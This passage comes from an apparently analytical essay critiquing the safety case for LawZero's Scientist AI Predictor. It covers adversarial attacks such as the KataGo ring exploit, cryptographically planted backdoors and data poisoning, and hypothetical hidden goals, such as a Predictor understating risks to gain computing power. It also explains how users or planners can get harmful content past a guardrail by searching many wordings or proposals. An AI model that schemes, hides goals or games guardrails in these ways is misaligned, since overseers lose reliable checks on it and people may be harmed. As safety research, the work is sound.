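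Their theorem explains why. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, errors that cover a given share of the surface are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole, so the edge of even a tiny cap is close to a typical point. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of one in a million, z is 4.75, and with n = 500 the distance is about 0.21. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap that covers a millionth of the surface is about 1.4 away from a typical point.

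The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far from typical points as errors of that frequency can be. Moving the errors much farther away would require making them far rarer, because halving the error rate hardly changes z.

A similar calculation applies to text, where changes come in whole steps. Suppose a query consists of 1,000 yes-or-no details, and the Predictor is wrong on one in a million of the possible combinations. A theorem about such combinations implies that changing about 75 details is enough to turn a typical query into one with a wrong answer, even if the errors are placed as far from typical queries as possible. By comparison, two random combinations differ in about 500 details. An adversary would still have to find the right 75, and nobody might care about the changed query.

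The theorem treats all points as equally likely, which real images and questions are not. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found a related pattern in image classifiers. The distance to the nearest error was roughly what they would expect from the classifiers' error rates on images with random noise. Neither result rules out a network with no errors. Such a network exists for the spheres task, and the theorem does not apply to it. But for a Predictor with a small positive error rate, random testing near ordinary questions may find no errors while an adversary with gradient access finds one quickly.

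### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested a much stronger network by attacking KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search through possible continuations refines both. The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program to beat it.

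The attacking program could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, any number of times, and use the answers to plan ahead, but it couldn't see the network's parameters or gradients. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by leading the program into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same tactic sometimes worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and beat leading programs without a computer's help.

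Letting KataGo search longer before each move made it harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Bengio and colleagues suggest countering attacks with extra computation at run time. This helped in Go, but the search used the same network to judge the positions it reached, and the network misjudged many of them in the same way.

KataGo's developers began training it on positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The second defence alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but new attackers trained specifically against each defence won 91% of games against the first, 81% against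 the second and 78% against the third.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to recognize particular versions of the trap, but not a reliable rule for when a ring is in danger. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove a Predictor's errors one at a time, because Go is a favourable case. Its rules are fixed and exact, programs can generate unlimited games, and self-play already trains them against an opponent playing to win.

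In other respects, Go makes the attacker's job easier. Winning a game shows that the opponent made a mistake somewhere, which gives the attacking program a clear training signal. Someone who attacks the Predictor would seldom get one, because the Predictor's errors are usually hard to recognize. Go attackers also needed millions of training games. The Predictor's operator could prevent a comparable number of queries by limiting and monitoring them, unless the attacker had a copy of the Predictor.

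## Whether low average error rules out hidden goals

KataGo's mistakes serve no purpose until an attacker finds them. LawZero's main safety claim concerns mistakes that would serve a hidden goal, which is an aim that a system pursues through its answers although no designer specified it. A Predictor with a hidden goal could still have a tiny average error. For example, it might understate the risk of every plan that would give it more computing power and answer all other queries correctly.

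### The argument from a unique optimum

LawZero argues that a Predictor with zero loss has no freedom to pursue a goal. Its premises are that each query has one correct probability and that, under Requirement 3.34 of the formal paper, only the posterior has zero loss.

Self-fulfilling forecasts seem to break the first premise. Suppose a bank will probably survive if the Predictor announces a 5% chance of collapse, but customers will rush to withdraw their money if it announces 90%. Either forecast could be accurate if announced, so a Predictor free to pick one would decide how likely the bank is to collapse. Bengio and colleagues ensure that each question has one correct answer by including the announcement in it. The Predictor estimates how probable a collapse is if the system announces 5%, or if it announces 90%. Ordinary program code outside the network then chooses which self-consistent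 forecast to release, following explicit rules that people can audit.

The posterior may also give some weight to theories in which a hidden agent is plotting harm. These theories predict that the agent will do harm, so giving them weight raises the reported risk but doesn't give the posterior a goal of its own.

So the argument holds at the endpoint of training, which real networks don't reach.

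### What a small positive loss leaves open

Suppose training brought every answer to within 0.01 of the posterior probability, and the Predictor reported three decimal places. Each query would then have up to 21 acceptable answers. That leaves little freedom, but a system that answers millions of queries could still use it to change the outcome of close decisions.

The training loss doesn't guarantee even this much, because errors on rare queries hardly affect it. Suppose π spreads its weight evenly over the 10^20 sensible questions counted earlier, and a hidden goal requires large errors on 10,000 of them. Those errors add at most 10^-16 to the average gap. A training run of a trillion queries has about one chance in 10,000 of drawing any of those 10,000 questions, so it will almost certainly end without directly correcting any of the errors.

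This calculation shows only that a low loss is compatible with such a pattern. Because a network does not store each answer separately, training on similar questions might correct these errors too. It is also unclear why a network would acquire this pattern.

### Planted behaviour that tests miss

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can have high average accuracy and still contain behaviour that a malicious trainer planted. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the network on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key win approval by changing an application very slightly.

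One of their constructions works with any network. It relies on digital signatures, which others can check but only the keyholder can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. Like the bank, a program that draws training queries from π lacks the key, so it would almost never encounter the errors it needs to correct. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that this kind of backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

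Reading a network's parameters doesn't always reveal a backdoor. For two simple kinds of network, a company could follow the agreed training method on the agreed data, tamper only with the random numbers used in training, and leave a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. If the same were possible for a method that trains robust networks, no efficient test could distinguish a network with an adversarial example close to every input from one with none.

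These proofs refute any general claim that low average error rules out planted goals. They don't show that hidden goals arise by accident, and a backdoor triggered only by a cryptographic key is extremely unlikely to arise that way.

An attacker who can only alter training data is also limited in what they can plant. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure can learn the backdoor's trigger from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the trigger. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In tests on four language models, attack and recovery succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the input. When recovering the trigger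 required solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko's result is mildly reassuring about goals that might enter the Predictor through its data, but it doesn't cover the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, which use channels other than labels. The defender also needs labelled examples of the hidden behaviour, which aren't available if nobody has noticed the goal.

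### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero replies that its training process gives a network no reason to develop a hidden goal. It illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's results. He can improve his accuracy by predicting a loss and then playing badly. If training rewarded the Predictor for forecasts that came true after their release, it would reward the same strategy.

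Requirement 3.36 of the formal paper therefore forbids any training signal that depends on the actual or likely effects of the Predictor's answers. The rule covers the objective, the updates to the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, since forecasting an effect doesn't require a preference for it. Later observations can enter the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary records. A company would break the rule even by withdrawing a Predictor because customers disliked its forecasts and then releasing one they preferred, since that would select for consequences.

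Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which they call consequence-invariance. Suppose two futures, A and B, are equally likely given the past, and we swap them throughout, so that every question about A becomes a question about B and vice versa. The swap turns a Predictor that steers events toward A into one that steers them toward B. Consequence-invariant training must give both Predictors the same loss and be equally likely to make corresponding changes to each. No such swap changes the exact posterior, so in this precise sense it has no preference between A and B.

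A trained network doesn't inherit this neutrality. If the random starting networks also treat A and B alike, training is just as likely to produce a Predictor that favours A as one that favours B, but the network from any single run may well favour one of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor can violate the symmetry by making lopsided errors, and that it will almost certainly do so at the start of training.

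The symmetry limits how often a given preference can arise. If swaps connect 1,000 mutually exclusive futures, at most one run in 1,000 can produce a Predictor that steers toward any particular one. This helps little with the harms that matter most, because an escape from human control differs from an ordinary afternoon in too many ways for any swap to exchange them while leaving the past and all the probabilities unchanged.

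The protection has gaps even in simple cases. The formal paper gives the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't pull the number toward 5 from both sides, because the same pull would be toward −5 in a mirror image of the world. It can pull the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues call the protection's dependence on available symmetries a critical caveat and don't analyse it further.

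So the requirement removes an important incentive to steer, but it doesn't limit the effects that a network's remaining errors happen to have. The main safety theorem addresses those effects.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The theorem starts with a harmful event H, which the designers specify. The event might be that the system has escaped human oversight, or that some actor has gained more than a set amount of power. To measure how much a Predictor contributes to H, Bengio and colleagues compare a world in which the system releases the answers that pass its guardrail with a world in which it releases nothing. They use log-odds, logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), and define

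a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | guarded answers from Q) − logit P_n(H | no answers),

or zero if this difference is negative. A Predictor is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds a threshold A_safe. For example, if releasing the answers raises the chance of H from 1% to 3%, then a_H is about 1.1, and the Predictor is dangerous if the threshold is 1.

The next step is to sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let ν_t be the probability distribution over Predictors after t training steps, so ν_0 describes untrained, random networks.

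- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band under ν_0.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

Theorem 5.26 gives a bound for every training step t:

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

The proof takes only a few lines. Writing B for a loss band,

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ_B ν_t(B) · ν_t(dangerous | B)

≤ Σ_B ν_t(B) · C_bad · ν_0(dangerous | B)

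≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ_B ν_t(B) = C_bad · R_shell.

The equality splits the dangerous Predictors by band, the inequalities apply the definitions of C_bad and R_shell, and the probabilities of the bands sum to one. If, in every band, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, a training run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous Predictor. Training moves networks from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, but the bound still holds because the same limit applies in every band.

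Unlike the argument from a unique optimum, the theorem also covers the stage before training has converged. It applies regardless of why a Predictor is dangerous, whether the cause is a planner that has somehow formed inside the network or an unlucky set of errors.

The whole difficulty is showing that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem follows by algebra once one assumes a limit on C_bad, and they accept that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

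### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The case for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariance. Training responds to signals such as gradients and prediction errors, none of which labels a Predictor as dangerous. It can favour dangerous Predictors over others with the same loss only if some of these signals happen to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues propose testing for such correlations among networks with similar losses, using proxies for dangerous behaviour.

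The argument for R_shell is that a difficult harmful plan needs many coordinated wrong answers, all in the right places and in the right direction. Very few of the ways a Predictor could have a given loss would produce that pattern of errors.

An appendix turns this into geometry. Give each of d queries its own dimension, so that a Predictor's errors form a direction in d-dimensional space, and suppose that m of the queries matter for H. If every direction is equally likely, the harm-related queries receive a share m/d of the squared error on average. The probability that their share reaches some higher value v is at most

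exp[−(d/2) · D(v ‖ m/d)], where D(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If 10,000 of a million queries matter for H, their average share of the error is 1%. If a Predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 2%, then by the formula the fraction of dangerous Predictors is below about 10^-849. The fraction is this small because there are so many dimensions.

Bengio and colleagues also give a reason to think that a planner inside the network would be hard to hide. It would have to appear among the unstated facts that the Explainer generates, where auditors could find it, or produce a pattern of errors that is rare according to the counting argument. They concede that some of the network's knowledge may never be expressed in words. Getting a system to report such knowledge is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

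### Where errors are cheap

The geometric argument depends on errors being equally likely to point in every direction. In Remark B.4, Bengio and colleagues admit that harmful errors may not be rare if they lie along flat directions of the loss, meaning changes to the Predictor that barely affect its training loss.

Rare queries supply such directions, since errors on them add little to the training loss. Suppose each of the 10,000 harm-related queries in the million has a hundredth of the training weight of an ordinary query. With a squared-error loss, an error of a given size on one of them then adds a hundredth as much to the loss. If all error patterns of equal loss are equally likely, these queries' average share of the unweighted squared error rises from 1% to about 50%. A typical Predictor is then far beyond the 2% threshold, and the bound of 10^-849 no longer applies.

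Requirement 5.17 is meant to prevent this by setting a minimum training weight for queries about harm. It covers every query whose released answer could affect the chance of H, and it works well against crude errors. If safety queries make up 10% of training and the Predictor understates the risk by 0.2 on all of them, the average gap rises by 0.02, which developers would easily notice.

Any one safety query can still be rare. Suppose 10^16 of the 10^20 questions concern safety and share 10% of the training weight equally. Each then has a weight of 10^-17, a thousand times more than before. The 10,000 errors needed to pursue a hidden goal still add at most 10^-13 to the average gap. A run of a trillion queries has about a 10% chance of including any of them, up from one in 10,000 but still too low to rely on. Designers could give more weight to the queries that a particular plan depends on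 if they knew which ones those were.

A network's errors also tend to be correlated, as KataGo's mistakes about rings of stones were. A Predictor that had never learned to recognize slow manipulation might approve every step of it, so a single gap in training could produce all the coordinated errors. The appendix allows for this in principle by counting only independent errors, but there may be three or four of those rather than 10,000, which would make the argument from high dimensions much weaker.

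Experiments could show that R_shell is large. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and having testers search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. An unsuccessful search would prove much less. If 300 independent runs produced no dangerous network, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of runs produce one, assuming the testers never miss any. R_shell is even harder to measure, because it refers to untrained networks that happen to have a low loss, which practically never turn up.

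Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the case where testers find no catastrophic inputs. It treats the testers as a random process that produces inputs, and the aim is to estimate the probability that this process produces a catastrophic one. A good estimate would be far more informative than a failed search. But it would apply only to those testers, and a cleverer attacker would have a different probability of success.

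### The chatbot example

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors might be with a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor serves as its guardrail and checks each reply before the user sees it. The harmful event is severe psychological damage to 100 people who were healthy at the start, which would take 100 harmful replies to each of them. The guardrail must therefore wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

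0.01^10,000 = 10^-20,000.

The paper gives the 1% only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. The example also assumes that each reply gets only one attempt.

Suppose instead that someone operating the chatbot can submit 1,000 wordings of each harmful reply and use any that the guardrail approves. The network stays fixed throughout. The original 1% is a share of Predictors, while this search depends on the share of wordings that one Predictor gets wrong. The two agree on average, because if 1% of Predictors misjudge each wording, the average Predictor misjudges 1% of wordings. Suppose again that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one wording passes at a given turn is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 0.99996, and the chance of success at all 10,000 turns is

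(1 − 0.99^1000)^10,000 ≈ 0.65.

The result depends very steeply on the number of attempts.

| Wordings tried per turn | Chance that every turn succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-20,000 |
| 100 | about 10^-1,979 |
| 500 | about 10^-29 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 0.99998 |

Finding a wording that passes takes about 100 attempts on average, so the whole plan takes roughly a million queries, which a program could easily submit. The Predictor is the same in the first row and the last. In the first row, the errors must happen to fall on 10,000 specified replies, whereas in the last, the user supplies the coordination by finding errors wherever they are and assembling them into a plan.

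The assumption that the guardrail's verdicts on different wordings are independent is a strong one, and here it favours the attacker. If the guardrail gave the same verdict on every wording of a reply, further attempts would not help and the chance would return to 10^-20,000. If the wordings fell into groups of ten that always received the same verdict, 1,000 attempts would count as only 100, and the chance would be about 10^-1,979. A Predictor that responds to a reply's meaning and ignores its phrasing would therefore be much safer, and the Scientist AI design aims for consistency between paraphrases. But an attacker can also change the content of a reply, the order of the conversation or the excuse for saying something harmful.

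Assuming that errors are independent between turns favours the defence. If 1% of Predictors have a blind spot that covers slow manipulation in general, 1% of them would approve the whole plan at the first attempt. Depending on how errors cluster, the same 1% error rate is compatible with almost any probability of approval between 10^-20,000 and near certainty.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes the general point in a different setting, where ten smart people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden tricks. The paper predicts that the AI will find a trick they miss. Such tricks are rare among all possible proposals, but that is little reassurance because the AI doesn't choose its proposals at random.

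### Does the definition still pick out a rare set?

The theorem remains true when users search for errors, but R_shell may no longer be small. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its guarded answers makes H sufficiently more likely under the posterior P_n. That probability depends on how P_n predicts people will use the answers, including how hard they will search for mistakes.

Suppose the posterior predicts that the chatbot's operator will try 1,000 wordings per turn. In the example with independent errors, about 65% of the Predictors in the band would let the whole plan through. If the plan succeeds, all of them are dangerous under the definition, so R_shell is at least 0.65. C_bad can't be below 1, since it must also hold at the start of training, before anything has changed. The theorem's upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is therefore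 at least 65%, and with 2,000 wordings it is practically 100%.

Even a small probability of a search can make H much more likely. If the posterior assigns a 10% probability to a search that succeeds against a particular Predictor, and H otherwise has a probability of 1%, the probability of H rises to about 11%. That raises its log-odds by 2.5, well above a threshold of 1.

If the posterior assigns zero probability to users searching, the same Predictors don't count as dangerous. R_shell may then be tiny, but the bound gives no protection if a user does search.

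The geometric version has the same weakness. Its bound applies only if a dangerous Predictor must have more error on the harm-related queries than a typical one. If the threshold for danger is 2% error and the average is 1%, dangerous Predictors are extraordinarily rare. But a user who can find and combine ordinary errors may need no more than the average amount. The threshold is then 1% or lower, and the formula gives no useful limit on how common dangerous Predictors are.

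Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their paper, along with harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. This scope is reasonable for a paper about hidden goals, but their definition of a dangerous Predictor doesn't contain this exclusion. It counts the harm that follows from a Predictor's answers, whether the coordination came from the network or its users. To match the stated scope, the definition would have to fix users' behavior independently of the Predictor's errors. The theorem would then support the narrower conclusion that training is unlikely to produce errors that form a harmful plan without anyone searching for them.

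Even this conclusion depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. LawZero goes further in its summary for general readers, stating without qualification that "SAI training does not produce a schemer".

### Having no hidden goal and being safe to optimize against

A Predictor without a hidden goal can still be unsafe for someone who searches through its answers. The network that missed the second flood theory has no goal, but a builder looking for the safest site could choose the field where its prediction is wrong.

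A Predictor can also have a hidden goal and still be safe for an optimizing user. Suppose it lowers its forecast chance of rain by up to one percentage point on dates that suit a particular hotel, but is never wrong by more than that on any query. The wedding couple can safely pick the date with the lowest forecast, because under the posterior it is at most two percentage points more likely to be wet than the best date available.

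The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano draws a related distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system meets an unfamiliar situation and performs badly, perhaps to an attacker's advantage. In a malign failure, it stays competent but uses its abilities for an unintended goal. Christiano doubts that developers can or need to eliminate every benign failure. He is more hopeful about eliminating malign ones, but he thinks the difficulty of guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case is one of the most likely reasons current approaches to alignment might fail.

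His hope rests partly on how networks learn. Gradient descent can make part of a network competent only if that part is active on training examples, so a part that does nothing during training is unlikely to contain a skilful planner. If a network fails malignly on some rare input, the machinery responsible was probably also active on ordinary inputs, where researchers who can interpret the network's internals might find it. This argument doesn't apply to benign errors, which can go unnoticed on queries that training never covered.

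This is a good reason to think hidden goals are rarer than exploitable errors. It is less reassuring for the Predictor than for a narrower network, because the Predictor has to forecast what scheming people and AI systems will do. Training would therefore build and exercise some ability to work out schemes. A hidden goal would still require the network to use that ability to choose its own answers, and consequence-invariant training gives it no reward for doing so. The size of the step from modelling schemers to scheming is an open question, which the counting argument in the formal paper doesn't settle.

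More capable systems may perform better on average without becoming correspondingly harder to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raised this possibility after attacks on superhuman game-playing programs, and criticized the common assumption that robustness would come with greater ability. If robustness doesn't, further training could strengthen the case against hidden goals while still leaving many errors for planners and adversaries to find.

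A worst-case bound would help with both problems because, unlike low average error, it limits the error on every answer. If no answer could differ from the posterior's by more than 0.001, a hidden goal would have almost no room to influence events, and a search would find no large approximation errors.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a blog post about the 2025 proposal, raises other objections to the project. It argues that training on human writing brings back the risk of an AI that plays a malicious character. LawZero plans to address this by recording most text as evidence about its authors, though nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what from conditional probabilities alone, without acting on the world. This objection is weaker, because people can run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the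 formal paper requires the Predictor to answer questions about interventions. The post's worry about competition is harder to dismiss. Laboratories that let their AI explore freely may make faster progress, which would pressure LawZero's users to make the Predictor part of an agent.

The same post describes a danger that would remain even with a perfect Predictor. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a correct plan whose steps include building a powerful AI agent. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee, and must separately assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a series of answers. Many released answers that each add negligible risk could together add a large risk, even if the Predictor had no hidden goal and all its probabilities were correct.

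## When the predictor approves or rejects a planner's proposals

The Predictor's first practical use may be as a guardrail that blocks proposed actions when their predicted risk of harm is too high. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to existing AI models.

Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that ordinary safety tests are spot checks, which can miss behaviour that appears only in deployment, and that a guardrail could assess each case as it comes up. This is an advantage, but the proposals may come from a planner that has already searched for the ones it ranks highest, so the Predictor has to be right about the queries this search selects.

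### The rule for one release

The formal paper states the rule for the Predictor's own answers. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. The predicted increase in log-odds is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold),

or zero if this is negative. Here c is the context, which can include earlier queries. Under Definition 5.11 of Bengio and colleagues, the system withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose. A guardrail for another AI system would compare taking an action with not taking it.

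LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing that answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7.

When harm is rare, a change in log-odds measures the relative increase in risk. Doubling a risk from one in a million to two in a million raises its log-odds by 0.69, about as much as doubling it from 0.001 to 0.002. This makes sense for catastrophes, but it requires very accurate estimates. Suppose an answer would raise the risk from 0.0001 to 0.001, an increase of 2.3 in log-odds. If the Predictor underestimates the second probability by only 0.0009, the calculated increase is zero. An average approximation gap of 0.001 would be excellent for weather forecasts,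 but it could hide a tenfold increase in this risk.

The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risk, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative action to fall back on. For example, a self-driving car needs a fallback because it keeps moving even if its guardrail rejects every proposed manoeuvre.

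### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable total

The threshold α applies to a single release, while A_safe, the threshold for a dangerous Predictor in Theorem 5.26, applies to the total increase in log-odds over the whole deployment. In Remark 5.28, Bengio and colleagues warn that many releases can each pass the test for α while their total increase exceeds A_safe.

This can happen even if every estimate is exact. Suppose α is 0.02, the chance of H starts at 1%, and the increases from separate releases add up. If typical proposals raise the log-odds by 0.001 each, 500 of them raise the log-odds by 0.5, and the chance of H rises to 1.6%. But if a planner chooses the proposals, and the most valuable ones are also the riskiest, it will tend to pick steps just under the limit. If each step raises the log-odds by 0.019, 500 of them raise the log-odds by 9.5, and the chance of H rises to 99%.

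For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, either equally or through a running budget. With A_safe = 1 and 10,000 releases, an equal share is 0.0001. A release could then raise a 1% risk to at most about 1.0001%. That increase of 0.000001 is a thousandth of an average gap of 0.001, so the Predictor could measure it only if its errors in the two risk estimates nearly cancelled.

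A budget also requires knowing how the separate increases combine into a total. They may not simply add up, just as two medicines that are safe alone can be dangerous together. Bengio and colleagues say that this relation would have to be established for a concrete deployment.

### Missing one harmful plan in a thousand

Errors in the estimates make selection more dangerous. Suppose a delivery company's planner draws up 100,000 driving schedules and ranks them by profit. The 1,000 most profitable are harmful because they leave drivers too little sleep, and the rest are safe. A guardrail approves every safe schedule and one in 1,000 harmful ones.

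If the company picked a schedule at random and submitted it, the chance that it would be harmful and still pass is one in 100,000. But the company wants the most profitable schedule that passes. If the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the top 1,000 passes is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

Any harmful schedule that passes the guardrail ranks above every safe one, so the company carries it out. This selection has made harm about 63,000 times as likely, though the guardrail is unchanged.

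The table gives this probability for other miss rates and other numbers of harmful plans ranked above the first safe one.

| Harmful plans at the top | Misses 1 in 1,000 | Misses 1 in 10,000 | Misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 1.0% |

A miss rate of one in a million would protect the company well, but it is hard to demonstrate. The predictor would have to catch about three million harmful plans in a row for testers to be 95% confident of it, and the result would apply only to plans like the ones they tested.

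As with the chatbot's wordings, errors shared between plans usually lower the probability that any bad plan is approved. If the guardrail gives the same verdict on all 1,000 schedules because they all cut sleep in the same way, the chance that any passes falls from 63% to 0.1%. The expected number of wrongly approved schedules is still one, because there is a 0.1% chance that the guardrail approves all 1,000. If it does, it will approve them every day. Such an error is at least easier to find, since testing a single schedule of that kind would reveal it.

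If the guardrail's errors are correlated with the planner's ranking, the probability that a harmful plan passes can be higher or lower. The miss rate of one in 1,000 is an average over some set of harmful plans, and the rate may be different at the top of the list. If the most profitable schedules are also the most blatantly harmful, the guardrail might miss only one in 100,000 of them, and the chance that any passes is 1%. If it instead misses one in 100 of them, the chance is 99.996%.

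The second case is plausible when the planner and the guardrail use the same Predictor. A network that underestimates how much tiredness slows drivers down will overestimate the profit from a sleepless schedule and also underestimate its danger. The same error then makes the planner rank the schedule higher and the guardrail approve it.

### A margin for the Predictor's errors

The designers can allow for errors by making the guardrail stricter than the risk they are willing to accept, as in Claim 4.18 of the formal paper. Suppose the approximation gap is at most δ on more than a share 1 − β of queries. To keep the posterior probability of harm below h, the guardrail approves an action only if the Predictor's estimate is below h − δ. With h = 5% and δ = 2%, the estimate must be below 3%. The posterior probability of harm is then below 5% unless the gap on that query exceeds 2%, which is the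 case for less than a share β of queries.

Bengio and colleagues expect β to approach zero with more computing power, but this claim relies on Assumption 4.13 and holds with high probability only over the assumed distribution of queries. If β is 0.001 and a planner keeps one of 1,000 queries drawn from that distribution, the chance that the kept query has a larger gap can be close to 63%.

Approval is a form of selection, so it can concentrate errors even without a planner. Suppose the guardrail approves only 1% of all queries, and the gap is larger than δ on 0.1% of all queries. If all those errors are on approved queries, a claim that holds for 99.9% of queries fails for 10% of the actions that go ahead.

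The margin also has to be smaller than the risk the designers want to exclude. If they want to keep the probability of a disaster below 0.1% but can trust the estimates only to within two percentage points, no estimate is low enough and the guardrail must reject every proposal.

How much a wider margin helps depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The guardrail misses a harmful plan when the guardrail's error is larger than the distance between the plan's correct score and the threshold. If errors are normally distributed, a miss rate of one in 1,000 requires a distance of 3.1 standard deviations, and one in a million requires 4.8. Increasing the distance by about half therefore cuts the delivery company's risk from 63% to 0.1%. But if errors exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x)³, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, the same reduction requires increasing the distance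 from 9 units to 99.

With the error estimates that Bengio and colleagues suggest, the guardrail could use a wider margin or abstain where the estimated error is high. But the estimator would have its own errors, and a planner's search can end at a proposal where both the predictor and the estimator are wrong.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory

Even a guardrail that uses an exact posterior can approve a dangerous action, because the posterior averages over theories and may give the true one a low weight. For the riverside field, the posterior chance of a flood was 19%, so a guardrail with a limit of 20% would let the builder go ahead. If the less likely theory is true, the risk is 91%.

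In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose judging each action by a plausible theory that predicts a high risk. In their first method, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm that the theory predicts for the action. It then selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. For the field, the products are 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.182, so the guardrail uses 91% and refuses.

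This works once there are enough data for the true theory to have the highest weight. Let w* and h* belong to the true theory, and w′ and h′ to the selected one. The selected theory has the largest product, so w′h′ ≥ w*h*. Since w* ≥ w′, it follows that

h′ ≥ h*.

The estimate is therefore at least as high as the true risk. This holds for every action at once, including the one a planner picks out of a million, because the weights don't depend on which action is under review. The margin in Claim 4.18 doesn't guarantee this.

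The result, Proposition 3.3, assumes that the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, and it includes no bound on how many are needed. Proposition 4.5 doesn't require independence and holds with any amount of data. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. (The 2024 paper calls this fraction α, but it is unrelated to the threshold for a release.) Its risk estimate is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If κ is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, where δ is now a chosen probability of failure, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at all times.

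The proof relies on evidence rarely counting heavily against the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior weight does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The true theory therefore has at least a 95% chance of always keeping at least one-twentieth of its prior weight. The weights add up to 1, so any theory with a weight of at least κ stays on the list.

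The guardrail also helps when data can't show which theory is right. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well and their relative weights never change. With a small enough κ, the guardrail keeps both and uses the higher estimate.

### What the harm bounds assume

The true theory must be among the candidates and have a positive prior weight. There can be infinitely many candidates, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The 2024 paper notes that, for independent data, the convergence result can be adapted to cases where the true theory is missing. The weight then goes to the theories closest to it. But the closest theory overall could still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

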